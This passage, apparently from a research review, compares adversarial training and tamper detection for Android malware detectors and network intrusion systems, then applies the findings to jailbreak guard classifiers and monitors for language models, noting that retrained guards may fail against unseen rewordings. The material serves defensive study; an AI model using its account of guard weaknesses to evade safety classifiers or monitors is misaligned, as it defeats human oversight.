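The paper also proves that a classifier withstands a given set of changes with probability $p$ exactly when the best possible attacker, limited to those changes, succeeds with probability $1-p$. This is nearly true by definition. A trained attack may be weaker than the best possible one, so an evasion rate of zero doesn't prove that $p$ equals 1.

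In August 2026, McFadden and colleagues, a team that included several of the same researchers, reported how far such protection extends. They hardened seven Android detectors against two attacks that add pieces of code from harmless apps. One was the greedy method of Pierazzi and colleagues, which picks the pieces that most lower the detector's score. The other used reinforcement learning to develop a general strategy, and the researchers kept every evasive example it produced while it was still learning. The table gives average evasion rates, in percent, after fifteen rounds of training. In every test, the attacker had full access to the hardened detector.

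| Test | Trained on greedy attack | Trained on learned attack |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy attack, same code pieces as in training | 35.6 | 16.3 |
| Learned attack, same code pieces as in training | 62.4 | 9.9 |
| Learned attack, training and attack limited to the same half of the pieces | 49.5 | 8.7 |
| Learned attack with all pieces, training limited to half | 96.1 | 91.3 |

Training on the learned attack protected the detectors against both attacks better than training on the greedy attack did. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to variety, since the greedy attack relies on a few pieces in each round, while the learned attack tries many combinations as it learns, including inefficient ones. A varied search may therefore be more useful than an efficient one for repairing a classifier.

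The last row matters most to defenders. Detectors that had stopped more than 90% of attacks stopped fewer than 10% once the attacker could use pieces of code not used in training. They had learned to withstand particular changes, and most of that protection didn't extend to new changes of the same general kind.

Hardening also made the detectors somewhat worse at ordinary detection initially. In the first month after training, the average F1 score was 74.8 for detectors hardened with the learned attack and 77.3 for those hardened with the greedy one, compared with 80.4 for the originals. Over three years, as both malware and harmless apps changed, the hardened detectors did slightly better than the originals, though all of them did poorly.

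Routine updates can undo some of the protection. McFadden and colleagues updated the hardened detectors every month with newly labelled apps, and evasion rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. When they added a round of new evasive examples to each update, evasion stayed at 0.6%, and detection was almost as good as with ordinary updates alone. The attackers in this test kept the strategy they had learned at the start, so it was easier to pass than the tests in the table.

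### Detecting the evasion itself

A defender can add a second classifier that looks for signs of tampering instead of strengthening the first. Bunzel and Siwakoti (July 2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested two such detectors on an attack that turns 235 packets into a picture and changes only the part that encodes the gaps between packets. The attack targets an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal traffic and makes larger errors on anything unusual.

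Their first detector calculates how much of the autoencoder's error lies in the timing part of the picture:

$$S = \frac{E_{\text{timing}}}{E_{\text{total}}}$$

It flags a window of 235 packets if $S$ is at least 0.16. For cameras, the average was about 0.04 on unaltered traffic and 0.32 on altered traffic. The second detector is a small autoencoder that reads only the timing values.

The first detector caught 99.7% of 39,058 altered windows and wrongly flagged two of 39,058 unaltered ones. The second caught 98.6% of 1,342 altered windows, with one false alarm. The first detector did much worse on a smart light bulb, where it caught only 28% of altered port scans and 24% of altered service scans. These two cases barely affect its overall rate because they can account for at most about 150 of the altered windows, given that it missed only 111 in total.

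Bunzel and Siwakoti also found that saving the altered traffic as packets largely undid the evasion. The gaps between packets had to be rounded to whole microseconds and the timestamps had to move forward, which brought the scores almost back to those of the original attack. They tested the first detector on altered pictures in memory, which evaded the autoencoder but hadn't been converted to packets. They tested the second on the saved packets, most of which no longer evaded the autoencoder. The high detection rates are therefore weak evidence about traffic that an attacker could send and that would still evade the autoencoder.

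They assume that the attacker doesn't know about either detector, and acknowledge that an attacker who did could optimise against the detectors or change something other than timing.

Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, trained an ensemble of decision trees to sort traffic records into three classes: normal, attack, and attack altered to evade detection. Alatawi altered records with eight standard methods, using a neural network as the surrogate, and used about 821,000 of them for training. On another 205,000 altered records, the average evasion rate was 3%, compared with 41% before the defence.

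The eight methods and the surrogate were the same in training and testing, and no attack targeted the finished ensemble. The result shows that the ensemble can recognise attacks made with methods used in its training. Alatawi describes this as robustness in this setting, not a general guarantee. The attacks also changed numerical records rather than the traffic itself, so nobody knows how many of the altered records correspond to traffic that could be sent.

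### Repairs for guard classifiers

Guard classifiers are also trained on evasive examples. The training data for Constitutional Classifiers included known and machine-generated jailbreaks, and Anthropic has said that it uses newly discovered ones for retraining. The malware results are a reason to read reports of such repairs carefully. A new classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocked one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases, which showed that the repair worked on that technique. There was similar evidence for the random forest, which stopped all but 7.8% of one attack.

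Some guard systems also detect attempts at evasion. Qwen3Guard's jailbreak category for requests resembles Alatawi's third class, since it labels the attempt to get around the rules as well as the harmful content. Brown and colleagues built a monitor to connect suspicious conversations, which is a separate layer like Bunzel and Siwakoti's detectors. Unlike those detectors, the monitor was tested by people who knew about it and could see its scores. Such tests are especially important for language models, because the adaptive attacks of Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed all 12 published defences they were tried on.

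Deleting exploitable features has no documented counterpart for guards that read text. Han and colleagues could remove a column from a table because people had chosen the columns, but a guard that reads text learns its own features, which are spread over many unnamed internal numbers. Designers can still decide what a guard reads, but in the best-documented change of this kind, the exchange classifier and the linear probe of Cunningham and colleagues both gave the guard more information. Like Han and colleagues' defence, the probe aims to rely on signals that a sender can't easily control.

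The near-zero evasion rates for malware also depended on a fixed list of changes that the attacker could make. No such list exists for language, where a sender can reword a request in ways that the training data doesn't cover. If guards behave like the Android detectors, retraining will protect them much better against known techniques than against new ones. No published study appears to have run the equivalent test on a guard, by holding back some kinds of rewording during training and then letting the attacker use them.
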